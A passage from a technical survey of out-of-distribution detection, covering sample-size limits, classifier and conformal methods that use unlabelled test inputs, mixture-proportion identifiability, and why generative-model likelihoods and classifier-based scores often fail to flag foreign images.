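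Even with samples from Q as well, the number of test inputs needed in the worst case still grows like 1/δ². Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* for the case where P and Q have bounded densities and are known only through samples. Within limits, more test inputs can make up for fewer training inputs. They observed this trade-off when looking for computer-generated images mixed in with CIFAR-10 photographs.

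Identifying individual shifted inputs can require much more training data. With n training inputs, no conformal p-value can be below 1/(n + 1). The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of flags that are false, flags a single input out of m only if its p-value is at most the tolerated share divided by m. *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (2026) applies this to gene editing, where selecting one guide molecule out of 2,000 with a tolerated share of 10% takes 19,999 reference molecules, while the public data set it considers has ten.

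The procedure needs fewer training inputs when there are many shifted inputs to find. In *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, Mary and Roquain (2021) show that if the procedure would find k shifted inputs with P known, it needs about m/k training inputs divided by the tolerated share to do nearly as well. For a million test inputs and a tolerated share of 10%, that is ten million training inputs if k = 1 and 100,000 if k = 100. They also prove that when n is much smaller than m, no procedure can, for every pair of distributions, both limit false flags and match the power available with P known. Their application, a search for faint galaxies, had about 3.3 million training inputs and about as many test inputs.

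## What do unlabelled test inputs reveal about the shift and its prevalence?

With only training data, an engineer has to guess where shifted inputs will fall. Unlabelled test inputs reduce the guesswork, even if nobody knows which are shifted, because shifted inputs give some regions a larger share of the test data than of the training data. With enough test inputs, the engineer can learn the best ranking of inputs without knowing Q or the prevalence δ, but cannot learn δ itself without a further assumption about Q.

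### Separating test inputs from training inputs

Blanchard and colleagues propose training a classifier to separate the training inputs from the unlabelled test inputs. Many of the test inputs come from P, so the classifier's two sets of examples overlap heavily, but it still learns the right ranking. Write f for the density of the test mixture M. Then

f(x)/p(x) = (1 − δ) + δq(x)/p(x).

If δ is above zero, the right side rises with the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). Ranking inputs by f/p therefore orders them by the likelihood ratio, which is optimal by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The engineer has samples from both M and P, so they can train a classifier to estimate f/p. They can then use held-out training inputs to set the threshold for a false positive rate of α.

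In the graded-scan example, suppose 10% of incoming scans come from the second hospital. Then f/p is 0.91 for dark scans, 0.94 for medium ones and 2.6 for bright ones. The likelihood ratios are 0.07, 0.4 and 17, so both quantities rank the three kinds of scan in the same order.

The method also works when shifted inputs fall where P is densest. In an earlier example, P was N(0, 1), Q was concentrated around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a density threshold had an AUC of only 0.06. If δ is 10%, the test inputs are 1.9 times as dense at 0 as the training inputs, so the classifier learns to flag inputs near 0. A single input near 0 looks normal, so the shift can be detected only from the unusually high number of inputs there.

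When δ is small, the classifier will score close to chance at telling training inputs from test inputs. With equal numbers of each and δ = 1%, even an ideal classifier labels at most 50.5% of them correctly. The classifier's AUC for this task is (1 − δ)/2 plus δ times its AUC for telling Q from P. For the graded scans at δ = 1%, this gives 0.504, although the same ranking separates the two hospitals with an AUC of 0.93.

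### The cost of a low prevalence

A real classifier only approximates the best ranking, and a low prevalence magnifies its errors. Suppose a detector's false positive rate is at most α + ε. Let e be the share of test inputs it leaves unflagged, minus the lowest share that any detector in its class can leave unflagged at a false positive rate of α. Blanchard and colleagues prove that its miss rate exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

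[e + (1 − δ)ε]/δ.

The proof assumes that some detector in the class has the lowest miss rate and a false positive rate of exactly α, which allowing randomized rules can ensure. The factor 1/δ appears because missed inputs are only a fraction δ × miss rate of the test inputs. If ε is zero and e is half a percentage point, the excess miss rate is at most 1 point at δ = 50%, 5 points at δ = 10% and 50 points at δ = 1%.

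For a class of detectors with finite VC dimension, e and ε shrink roughly like one over the square root of the smaller sample size. If δ falls tenfold, keeping the same guarantee therefore takes about a hundred times as many inputs of both kinds. Detecting a rare shift that overlaps P requires the same 1/δ² growth in sample size.

If δ = 0, the test inputs contain no information about Q. The classifier is then trained to separate two samples from the same distribution, so its ranking is arbitrary. Blanchard and colleagues suggest mixing a few artificial, uniformly distributed inputs into the test sample. If δ = 0, these are the only unusual inputs, and the classifier learns to flag regions of low density, as if Q were uniform. If δ > 0 and the test sample is large, the real shifted inputs outnumber the artificial ones. The share of artificial inputs has to shrink as the samples grow, but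 in theory a slow decrease is better when δ = 0 and a fast one is better when δ > 0.

Experiments tested these ideas on 18 standard classification data sets, using one class as P and the other as Q. The classifier in the theorem would take too long to compute, so the experiments used the ratio of two kernel density estimates instead. The table gives the AUC on fresh test inputs for four of the data sets.

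| Data set | Density threshold | Classifier, δ = 50% | δ = 20% | δ = 10% | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Splice | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Heart | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Thyroid | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

On the first two, the density threshold does worse than guessing because the shifted inputs tend to lie where P is dense, and even a small share of them in the test sample helps the classifier. On the other two, the assumption behind density thresholds suits the data. The classifier beats the density threshold on the heart data only at δ = 50%, and does worse on the thyroid data at every prevalence. It had the higher AUC on 14 of the 18 data sets at δ = 50%, but on only 7 at δ = 10%, where the smallest data sets had fewer than ten shifted inputs to learn from. Adding as many artificial inputs as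 there were test inputs raised its AUC on the heart data at δ = 10% from 0.59 to 0.78, almost as high as the density threshold's.

### Later inputs

The detector learns to detect the particular Q in the unlabelled sample, so its guarantee covers later inputs only if Q stays fixed. Suppose P is N(0, 1) and the shifted inputs in the unlabelled sample come from N(1, 1). With enough data, the detector learns to flag x > 1.645 at α = 5%, which catches 26% of the shifted inputs. If later shifted inputs come from N(−1, 1) instead, the same rule catches 0.4% of them, while flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch 5% on average. The density threshold |x| > 1.96 catches 17% in both cases.

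The prevalence δ can change, though, because the best ranking is the same for every δ above zero. An engineer could collect the unlabelled sample during an outbreak, when shifted inputs are common, and use the detector afterwards.

P must not change either. If the first hospital replaces a scanner after collecting its training data, its own new scans differ from the old ones, and the classifier learns to flag them along with the second hospital's. The unlabelled data can't show whether a scan differs because of the new scanner or because it came from the second hospital.

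### Why the data do not determine the prevalence

Suppose the engineer has unlimited training and test data and therefore knows P and M exactly. The equation M = (1 − δ)P + δQ still has many solutions. Starting from any of them, one can count a further share γ of the inputs from P as shifted:

M = (1 − δ − γ)P + (δ + γ)Q′, where Q′ = (δQ + γP)/(δ + γ).

Blanchard and colleagues point out that even δ = 1 and Q = M is a solution. Every solution produces the same observable data, so δ is not identifiable.

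One can only go so far in the other direction, because Q cannot have negative probabilities. The largest share of P that one can remove from M and still leave a valid distribution is

κ = inf f(x)/p(x) = (1 − δ) + δ inf q(x)/p(x),

where the infimum, or greatest lower bound, is over inputs that P can produce. (If P is continuous, one ignores sets of probability zero.) The smallest prevalence that can explain the data is therefore

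1 − κ = δ(1 − inf q(x)/p(x)).

The quantity 1 − κ equals δ exactly when q/p comes arbitrarily close to zero somewhere in P's support. Q is then irreducible with respect to P, meaning that Q is not a mixture containing a positive share of P, and δ is identifiable. Otherwise, 1 − κ underestimates δ.

For the graded scans with δ = 10%, f/p is smallest for dark scans, where it is 0.907, so the smallest possible prevalence is 9.3%. The second hospital does produce some dark scans, but the data would be the same if it produced none and sent 9.3% of the scans, with 91% of those bright and 9% medium.

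The gap can be much larger. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], and compare two cases:

- **Q has density 2x, and δ is 10%.** The mixture's density is f(x) = 0.9 + 0.2x. Its lowest value is 0.9, at x = 0, so 1 − κ is 10%, the true prevalence.
- **Q has density 0.5 + x, and δ is 20%.** The mixture's density is again 0.9 + 0.2x, so 1 − κ is again 10%, half the true prevalence.

The second Q is an even mixture of P and the first Q, so half of its inputs look like normal ones. For any other prevalence, the same calculation gives δ in the first case and δ/2 in the second.

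Detection succeeds in both cases, since M differs from P. Ranking succeeds too, because both likelihood ratios rise with x. The best detector therefore flags the largest readings. At α = 5%, it flags x > 0.95, which is 5.475% of test inputs in either case. But 18% of these flags are correct if δ is 10%, and 27% if δ is 20%. The power is 9.8% and 7.4% respectively. An engineer with the best possible detector and unlimited unlabelled data may still be unable to work out how often its flags are correct.

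Irreducibility depends on whether Q avoids some training inputs, not on whether it adds new ones. In the X-ray data from the first section, the Mount Sinai collection included side views and the NIH collection did not. If Mount Sinai is the training hospital and NIH scans are the shifted ones, Q avoids side views, so δ is identifiable. If the roles are reversed, any side view must be foreign. But if 4% of the test scans are side views, this shows only that δ is at least 4%, because the engineer doesn't know what share of the foreign scans are frontal.

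Sanderson and Scott note in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) that Q can be irreducible even if P and Q have the same support. This happens, for example, when P and Q are normal distributions with different means and Q's variance is no larger than P's. If P is N(0, 1) and Q is N(1, 1), q/p tends to zero as x → −∞. If Q instead has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, q/p never falls below ½, and the smallest possible prevalence is again δ/2.

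### Bounding the prevalence from below

Any detector gives a lower bound on δ. Suppose it flags a share α of inputs from P and a share s of the test inputs. At most (1 − δ)α + δ of the test inputs can have triggered a flag, so

δ ≥ (s − α)/(1 − α).

If a detector flags 5% of training inputs and 12% of test inputs, then δ is at least 7.4%. With 10,000 training inputs and 10,000 test inputs, the 95% lower confidence limit is about 6.7%, provided that the engineer chose the detector before looking at these data. Blanchard and colleagues give a version that remains valid if the engineer searches a class of detectors for the best bound. It assumes nothing about P, Q or δ beyond independent sampling. A lower limit above zero also shows, at the same confidence level, that a shift is present.

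The best bound often comes from a detector that flags nearly everything. For the graded scans at δ = 10%, flagging only the bright scans gives a bound of 8.4%. Flagging the medium scans as well raises it to 9.3%, because the detector then accepts only dark scans, where q/p is lowest. In continuous data, shrinking the accepted region brings the bound closer to 1 − κ but leaves fewer inputs for estimating it.

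No useful upper bound on the prevalence exists in general, even if the engineer assumes that Q is irreducible. For any test mixture M, there is a distribution Q′ that matches M except that it never produces readings in one interval a billionth wide. If P can produce readings there, Q′ is irreducible, so if every test input came from Q′, the true prevalence would be 100%. A sample of ordinary size from Q′ would look the same as one from M. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, if P is continuous, an upper bound that is valid 95% of the time for all P and all irreducible Q must equal 100% at least 95% of the time. The result does not apply if the number of possible inputs is finite.

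### How fast can an estimate converge?

For any fixed P and irreducible Q, the best lower bound converges to δ as both samples grow. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for a sequence of increasingly flexible classes of detectors. Sanderson and Scott note, as a small correction, that the strongest form of convergence also requires a limit on how unequally the two samples grow.

However, the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that irreducibility only requires q/p to approach zero, possibly in ever smaller regions. Suppose P is uniform on [0, 1], Q has density 2x and δ is 10%. An engineer who knows P can count the test inputs between 0 and some cutoff t, and estimate δ as one minus the ratio of this count to the number expected under P. The average estimate is δ(1 − t), which is below δ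 because Q produces a few inputs below t.

With 10,000 test inputs, t = 0.5 gives an average estimate of 5% with a standard deviation of 1 point. With t = 0.1, the average is 9%, but the standard deviation is 2.9 points. If the engineer chooses t to balance the two errors, the total error shrinks like m^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many test inputs. If Q instead has density 1.1x^0.1, which falls to zero much more abruptly, the error shrinks like m^(−1/12), and the same reduction takes a trillion times as many. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, however large the samples, every estimator has an average error above the same positive constant for some P and Q.

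An anchor set, a region with positive probability under P and zero probability under Q, removes the difficulty. The side views are an example when Mount Sinai is the training hospital. If Q never produces readings below 0.1, the estimate with t = 0.1 has no bias, and a hundred times as many test inputs make it ten times more accurate. Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, was the first to prove a convergence rate under an assumption of this kind. Yao and colleagues report that the error is of order √(log N/N), where N is the size of the smaller sample.

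The estimator behind that result is impractical to compute. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, give a practical one that subtracts a trial share of P from the test mixture and measures how far the remainder is from the nearest valid probability distribution. This distance is zero while the trial share is at most κ and grows beyond that. With finite samples, the estimate is the trial share at which the distance clearly begins to rise.

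Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that the error is of order 1/√N under a condition they call separability, which requires a smooth function whose average under Q equals its minimum and whose average under P is higher. Such a function plays the role of an anchor set. If its average under Q only comes close to the minimum, the estimate may keep a small bias however large the samples are.

A change in the mix of known classes also complicates the estimate. If pneumonia becomes more common at the first hospital, the hospital's scans no longer follow the training distribution, and the drop in healthy scans can be mistaken for the presence of foreign ones. Sanderson and Scott therefore estimate each known class's share separately, as the largest share of that class that can be removed from the test mixture. They estimate δ as the share that remains after subtracting all the known classes. The method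 requires that no mixture of the other classes, including the unseen one, contain a share of the class being estimated. They argue that this is reasonable for handwritten digits because each digit has some examples written so clearly that nobody could mistake them for another digit.

### When Q contains a share of P

Irreducibility often fails in practice. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) describes a gamma-ray detector that picks up both a known source, such as caesium-137, and background radiation. The source corresponds to P and the unknown background to Q. The background produces rays at every energy the source does, so q/p never approaches zero. Estimates based on κ then attribute part of the background to the source.

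They show that partial knowledge about the origin of some inputs can replace irreducibility. Choose any region A that P can reach, and let s be the highest probability, over inputs in A, that a test input with that value came from P. Then

1 − δ = s × inf f(x)/p(x),

with the infimum over A only. Irreducibility is the special case in which A is all of P's support and s = 1. In the example with Q's density equal to 0.5 + x and δ = 20%, the smallest value of f/p is 0.9, at x = 0. If an expert can establish that 8 out of 9 test inputs near 0 come from P, then 1 − δ = (8/9) × 0.9 = 0.8, and the engineer recovers the true prevalence.

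The engineer randomly discards some test inputs from A so that those remaining satisfy irreducibility, applies an existing estimator, and rescales the result. If the expert's figure is too high, the estimate of δ is still too low, but no lower than it would be without the expert. This guarantee does not hold if the figure is too low. For gamma rays, physicists can estimate a minimum level of background at certain energies, which gives an upper limit on the share of rays from the source.

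Yao and colleagues try to reduce the bias without such knowledge. They choose a small region where q/p is low and move Q's inputs in that region over to P, so that only the new P has inputs there. In the example above, moving Q's readings below 0.1 would give a prevalence of 18.9%, close to the true 20%. But the calculation assumes we can tell which test inputs in the region came from Q. The data would be identical if δ were 10% and Q had density 2x, so no procedure using only the data can give an answer near 20% in one case and near 10% in the other.

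*Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto, 2026) uses a different kind of assumption. It considers several unlabelled mixtures of the same distributions in different, unknown proportions, and assumes that each distribution has some pair of features that are independent of each other. One can then search for combinations of the mixtures in which a pair of features is independent. Under further conditions, these combinations are exactly the original distributions.

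Suppose an engineer has training scans from one hospital, with distribution P, and a batch of test scans, of which a share δ = 20% come from a second hospital. Scans can carry two marks, each present on 50% of scans at the first hospital and 70% at the second, and the marks are independent of each other at both. They are correlated in the test batch, because a scan with one mark is more likely to come from the second hospital and therefore to have the other. The engineer can subtract different shares of P from the test distribution and check whether the marks are still correlated in the remainder. The correlation disappears when the subtracted share is 80%, which gives the correct prevalence of 20%. Without the independence assumption, the data would allow a prevalence as low as 12.8%, because the second hospital also produces scans with neither mark.

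Kanamori and colleagues argue that this assumption is easier to check than irreducibility, which concerns a distribution that nobody observes. An engineer can test on held-out data whether the marks are independent in the remainder. This advantage is limited, because the data and the test result would be exactly the same if the true prevalence were 40% and half of the shifted scans followed P. Kanamori and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no combination of the distributions produces independence by accident. They show that such accidents are rare among arbitrary distributions, but a Q that contains a share of P is not arbitrary.

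### Limiting the share of false flags

An engineer who can't determine δ can still bound the share of a detector's flags on test inputs that are false. This share is (1 − δ)α/s, where s is again the share of test inputs the detector flags, so any lower bound on δ gives an upper bound on it. If a detector flags 5% of training inputs and 12% of test inputs, at most 42% of its test flags are false if nothing is known about δ, and at most 39% if δ is at least 7.4%. Blanchard and colleagues give versions of this bound that allow for sampling error.

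Most work on the problem controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false, counting a batch with no flags as zero. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure from the previous section does this. It finds the largest k for which at least k of the m test inputs have p-values of at most kt/m, where t is the tolerated share, and flags those inputs. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the rate with conformal p-values, but the scores behind their p-values come from training data alone and so cannot adapt to Q.

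Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, combine conformal p-values with the classifier approach in a method called AdaDetect. A simple combination would fail. A classifier that has seen which inputs are training inputs and which are test inputs can memorise them, and then even test inputs from P score higher than training inputs. AdaDetect prevents this in four steps:

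1. Split the training inputs into two parts, and pool the second part with the test inputs.
2. Train a classifier to separate the first part from the pool, without indicating which inputs in the pool are test inputs.
3. For each test input, compute a p-value from the share of training inputs in the pool that score higher.
4. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to these p-values.

The classifier treats everything in the pool alike, so its scores for test inputs from P behave like its scores for the training inputs in the pool. Adding training inputs to the pool lowers the proportion of shifted inputs, but by the same formula as before, this does not change the best ranking.

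Marandon and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most t(1 − δ), where δ is now the actual share of shifted inputs in the batch. The bound holds for any sample size and any classifier, provided that no scores tie and that the training inputs and the test inputs from P are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same P are exchangeable, but draws from a P that drifts over time are not. The bound doesn't require irreducibility, and each shifted input can come from a different distribution, because the method is applied only to the batch it was trained on.

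If δ is large, the procedure is stricter than it needs to be. A variant estimates 1 − δ from the p-values and adjusts the threshold. Inputs from P have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the number of p-values above ½, doubled and divided by m, is roughly 1 − δ. Shifted inputs with large p-values make this estimate too high and so again understate the prevalence. This error is safe here because it leads to fewer flags. Marandon and colleagues prove that the variant keeps the false discovery rate below t.

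AdaDetect was tested on six real data sets with 5,000 training inputs and 1,000 test inputs, of which 100 were shifted. The tolerated share of false alarms among flagged inputs was 10%. The comparison method used conformal p-values from an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector that learns only from training inputs. The table shows the share of shifted inputs each method found, averaged over 100 runs.

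| Data set | Isolation forest | AdaDetect with a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% |
| MNIST | 0% | 3% |

No method's average share of false flags exceeded 10%. The guarantee applies only to this average, so the share in a single batch can be higher. On the credit-card data, AdaDetect's share averaged 9% with a standard deviation of 4 points, so it probably exceeded 10% in many runs.

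The choice of classifier greatly affected power. In the MNIST test, P consisted of handwritten fours and Q of nines. With a convolutional neural network, which suits images, AdaDetect found 93% of the nines instead of 3%. A similar network trained only on fours found 3%, so most of the improvement came from the unlabelled nines rather than the network. On the Musk data, a support vector machine found 40%.

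Unlabelled data help less when the shift is very rare. The theorem on AdaDetect's power requires δ to be well above √(V/m), where V is the classifier's VC dimension and m is the number of test inputs, assuming the training samples are about as large as the test batch. With V = 100 and 10,000 test inputs, √(V/m) is 10%. Heavy overlap between P and Q also prevents any method from finding many shifted inputs with few false flags. In the example where f(x) = 0.9 + 0.2x and δ is 10%, even a reading of exactly 1 has an 82% chance of coming from P, so a procedure limited to 10% false flags should flag practically nothing.

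*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to shifts in the relation between variables. For example, a bicycle-hire scheme may often see 500 rentals in an hour, but not at three in the morning. The method therefore compares each test input mainly with inputs recorded under similar conditions. This leaves few training inputs for each comparison, so the method also uses test inputs, giving less weight to those that a classifier rates as likely to be shifted.

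The resulting p-values depend on one another in a way that the usual proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each test input, after recomputing the other p-values as if that input belonged to the training data. They prove that this keeps the false discovery rate below the tolerated level in finite samples, provided that the conditions, such as the hour of the day, have the same distribution in the training and test data. In their experiments, the rate also stayed below that level under some departures from this assumption. If the engineer observes the outcome as well as the input, such a method can detect a concept shift, which no test on the inputs alone can do.

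## What do practical detectors assume, and do experiments support it?

Engineers usually choose a detector by picking a score that seems likely to be unusual for out-of-distribution inputs and trying it on a few data sets. They rarely specify which shifted distributions Q it should detect. Each score still works only for some Q, and experiments show a good deal about which ones.

### Foreign images that look more likely than the training data

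The most obvious score is the density that a generative model trained on images from P gives to an image. The detector flags images with low density. In 2019, teams led by Eric Nalisnick and Dan Hendrycks reported that this can fail badly. Zhang and colleagues recount that models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher densities to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and that models trained on Fashion-MNIST's clothing gave higher densities to MNIST's digits than to Fashion-MNIST images.

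In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured the failure for Glow and PixelCNN++. With CIFAR-10 as P and house numbers as Q, the AUCs were 0.069 and 0.076, respectively. The models therefore assigned a higher density to a random house number than to a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 93% of the time. Flagging high densities instead would have worked well on house numbers, but it would have done slightly worse than guessing on celebrity faces, where Glow's AUC was 0.54.

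Yet a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers. Researchers have proposed two explanations for how a model can assign high density to an image and still never generate it.

### The typical set

One explanation is that house numbers really do have a high density under P. Coin flips show how an outcome can have a high density and still almost never occur. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and we flip it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion. Any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails is about 850 billion times less likely, but there are 2.4 × 10²³ such sequences, so together they have a probability of 9%. The probability of getting between 65 and 85 heads is about 98%.

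The typical set contains the sequences whose average log-probability per flip is close to its expected value. It has nearly all the probability, but it leaves out the most likely sequence.

*SCOPED* (2025) describes the same effect for a high-dimensional normal distribution. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If these were independent draws from N(0, 1), the density would be highest at the origin, but nearly every image would lie about 55 units (√3072) away from it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) uses this to explain why training images often get low densities. For the same reason, the typicality test flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones.

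The explanation requires house numbers to lie within P's support. The process that produced CIFAR-10 could then produce a house number, but so rarely that nobody would ever see one.

### Small errors in the model

Zhang and colleagues prefer the other explanation, that house numbers have zero density under P and the trained models estimate this density incorrectly. They calculate that a model can have this error and still almost never generate a house number.

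Let P be uniform over a million images and Q uniform over 100 others. Suppose a trained model moves 0.01% of the probability from P's images to Q's. Each of Q's images then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and each of P's has slightly less, 10⁻⁶ − 10⁻¹⁰. Because every image from Q has a higher probability than every image from P, a detector that flags low-probability images has an AUC of zero. But only one in 10,000 images the model generates comes from Q, and the average negative log-likelihood of images from P rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156.

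In general, if P and Q are uniform over N_P and N_Q images, the model only has to misplace a share of probability greater than

N_Q/(N_P + N_Q).

This is tiny when Q's support is much smaller than P's. Zhang and colleagues find that plausible for smooth images such as digits, but concede that it is hard to check. Solid-colour images are an extreme case, because the first pixel determines all the others. At CIFAR-10's size, there are only about 17 million of them, out of more than 10^7000 possible images.

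Training also pushes errors in this direction. The usual objective, maximum likelihood, heavily penalises a model for giving training images a low density but hardly penalises it for placing a little probability elsewhere. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) ranks CIFAR-10 test images by their density under many kinds of model. Images with smooth backgrounds and little detail get the highest densities, and intricate ones get the lowest. Models trained on a single image produce the same order. Such a model cannot have learned how common smooth images are, so the order must come largely from how the networks are built and trained.

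A model can fit its data well without making this error. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ with an extra term that lowers the density of known foreign images, and the model fitted its own data as well as it did without the term.

### Is the typical set the right set?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If we replace one sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails in the typical set for the 100 coin flips with the sequence of 100 heads, the new set has the same size and a slightly higher probability. A detector using the new set would accept 100 heads and reject an unremarkable sequence. Both sets are small and have nearly all the probability, so those properties cannot make the typical set special.

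The likelihood ratio explains why 100 heads still looks suspicious. A two-headed coin always produces that sequence, so the ratio is about 3 trillion, and flagging the sequence reduces mistakes even if only one coin in a trillion has two heads. Nobody knows of a coin that always produces one particular jumble of heads and tails. The suspicion therefore comes from what we know about possible Qs, and P's typical set is useful only when it agrees with that knowledge.

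*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that typicality depends on the quantity measured. In the normal example with 3,072 dimensions, the origin is highly unusual in its distance from the centre but ordinary in the average of its coordinates. A point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical distance, √3072, but its average is 55 standard deviations from zero.

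Zhang and colleagues also object to the idea of overlapping supports because a wrong model of P can then detect shifts better than the right one, which they consider implausible. They cite the earlier experiment on celebrity faces, where a briefly trained Glow model had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density. That model needed 3.67 bits per colour value to describe images from P, instead of 3.45. It gave lower densities to both kinds of image, but lowered those of the faces more.

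This is a good demonstration that density is the wrong score when supports overlap, but it is little evidence of whether CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap. Li and colleagues give a simple example of the same effect, where P is N(0, 1) and Q is N(2, 1). Scoring by the correct density gives an AUC of 0.86, while scoring by a model that wrongly centres the training data at −3 gives 0.92, the best possible.

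### Why data cannot settle the dispute

The typical-set account still has defenders. *SCOPED* uses it to define out-of-distribution inputs, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) presents it alongside the rival view that low-level features dominate a model's density. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the effect could arise in real data. If out-of-distribution inputs lie closer to the peak along directions where the training data barely vary, those directions can dominate the density. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) calls the typical-set hypothesis contested and agrees more with Zhang and colleagues, though not on every point.

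Nalisnick's typicality test can be defended without assuming any overlap. Zhang and colleagues note that the test used the trained model's typical set, not that of the true P. If the model gives out-of-distribution images unusually high densities for any reason, flagging unusually high densities will catch them. Zhang and colleagues accept this and regard the test as a correction for estimation error.

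No realistic training set is enough to determine whether the supports overlap. Let P be uniform over 10¹² images and Q uniform over 100 others, and let P′ be a mixture that draws from Q with probability one in a billion and from P otherwise. Under P, the supports are disjoint and a perfect density model detects every image from Q. Under P′, each of Q's images is ten times as likely as each of P's, so a perfect density model ranks all of Q's images as more in-distribution than P's. But a training set of 50,000 images from P′ has only a 0.005% chance of containing any of Q's images.

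The overlap also barely affects the best detector's performance. Flagging Q's 100 images causes no false alarms under P and one per billion inputs under P′. The explanations differ mainly in the remedy they imply. If estimation error is the cause, better density models should eventually solve the problem.

So far, better models have not reliably improved detection. Li and colleagues trained flow models of several sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. Models that fitted the faces better did not consistently detect more, and the AUC eventually fell as the fit improved. In another test, they represented ImageNet images by a classifier's features and modelled each class as a normal distribution. Gradually replacing the estimated covariance with the identity matrix made the fit worse but steadily improved detection. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected photographs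 of textures very poorly but photographs of plants and animals reasonably well.

Zhang and colleagues could answer that these models still have the wrong kind of error, since in their calculation a difference of 0.0001 in average log-likelihood was enough to ruin detection. Under either explanation, an engineer can't judge a detector by how well its density model fits the training data.

Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, distorts each image before computing its density, and distorts it more the less it resembles the stored training images. This restores the expected order, with higher densities for in-distribution images, even when the model receives meaningless noise in place of the image. In that case, the useful information must come from the comparison with stored images, because the density model no longer receives the image.

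### Detectors built on a classifier

Most practical detectors reuse the classifier they protect. The network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, then uses them to compute one score per class, the logit. A final step converts the logits into class probabilities. Detectors use different parts of this computation, so they make different assumptions about Q.

| Detector | When it flags an input | Where it works |
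|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | No class has a high probability | Q's inputs fall between the known classes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Its features are far from every class average | Q's features differ in directions in which the training features vary little |
| Nearest neighbour | Its features are far from all stored training features | A gap separates P and Q in feature space |
| Outlier exposure | No class has a high probability, after training on outliers to make this so | Q's inputs resemble those outliers |

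The Mahalanobis distance of an input x is the smallest value, over all classes c, of

(e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where e(x) is the feature vector, μ_c is the average for class c and Σ is the covariance of the training features within classes. Large values correspond to a low density under a model with one normal distribution per class. The detector is therefore close to a density threshold in feature space, and it inherits the assumption that Q is spread evenly there.

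None of these detectors can recover information that the features leave out. A network can learn to separate cats from dogs without computing anything that separates both from aeroplanes. Li and colleagues conclude that such detectors test for the wrong thing. Logits measure how clearly an input belongs to one known class rather than another, and features measure how similar it is to training inputs in the respects that matter for classification, but neither directly measures whether the input came from P.

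In one experiment, a network trained to recognise CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. Dogs were the shifted inputs. Their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUC of 0.54. Other networks can tell cats from dogs, so the failure comes from this network's features rather than from an overlap between the two distributions.

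To see how much information the features retain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet images and shifted images. It could not clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of similar photographs from other classes. Even with features from DINOv2, the largest network, its AUC was below 95%. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better, so that claim is too strong. The result still shows that the choice of score is not the only problem.

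They also measured how much worse the Mahalanobis detector performs when it is built without knowledge of Q. Using the shifted images to choose the number of principal components raised its AUC by more than ten points on average. The components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals, so no choice made in advance is best for every Q.

### Confident mistakes and ambiguous training images

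A detector based on the highest class probability fails in two ways. It flags ordinary images that could belong to several classes, and it accepts out-of-distribution images that strongly resemble one class. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and the AUC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Out-of-distribution photographs of striped textures received class probabilities like those of ordinary ImageNet images, and the detectors did little better than guessing at telling the two apart.

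The detector missed an average of 66.5% of shifted images across 14 networks and three shifted data sets when it falsely flagged 5% of ImageNet images, so its power was about a third. With ResNet-50, it missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD images and 66% of texture images, compared with 56% and 48% with the largest DINOv2 network. Larger networks trained on more varied data improved detection, but the detector was still far from reliable.

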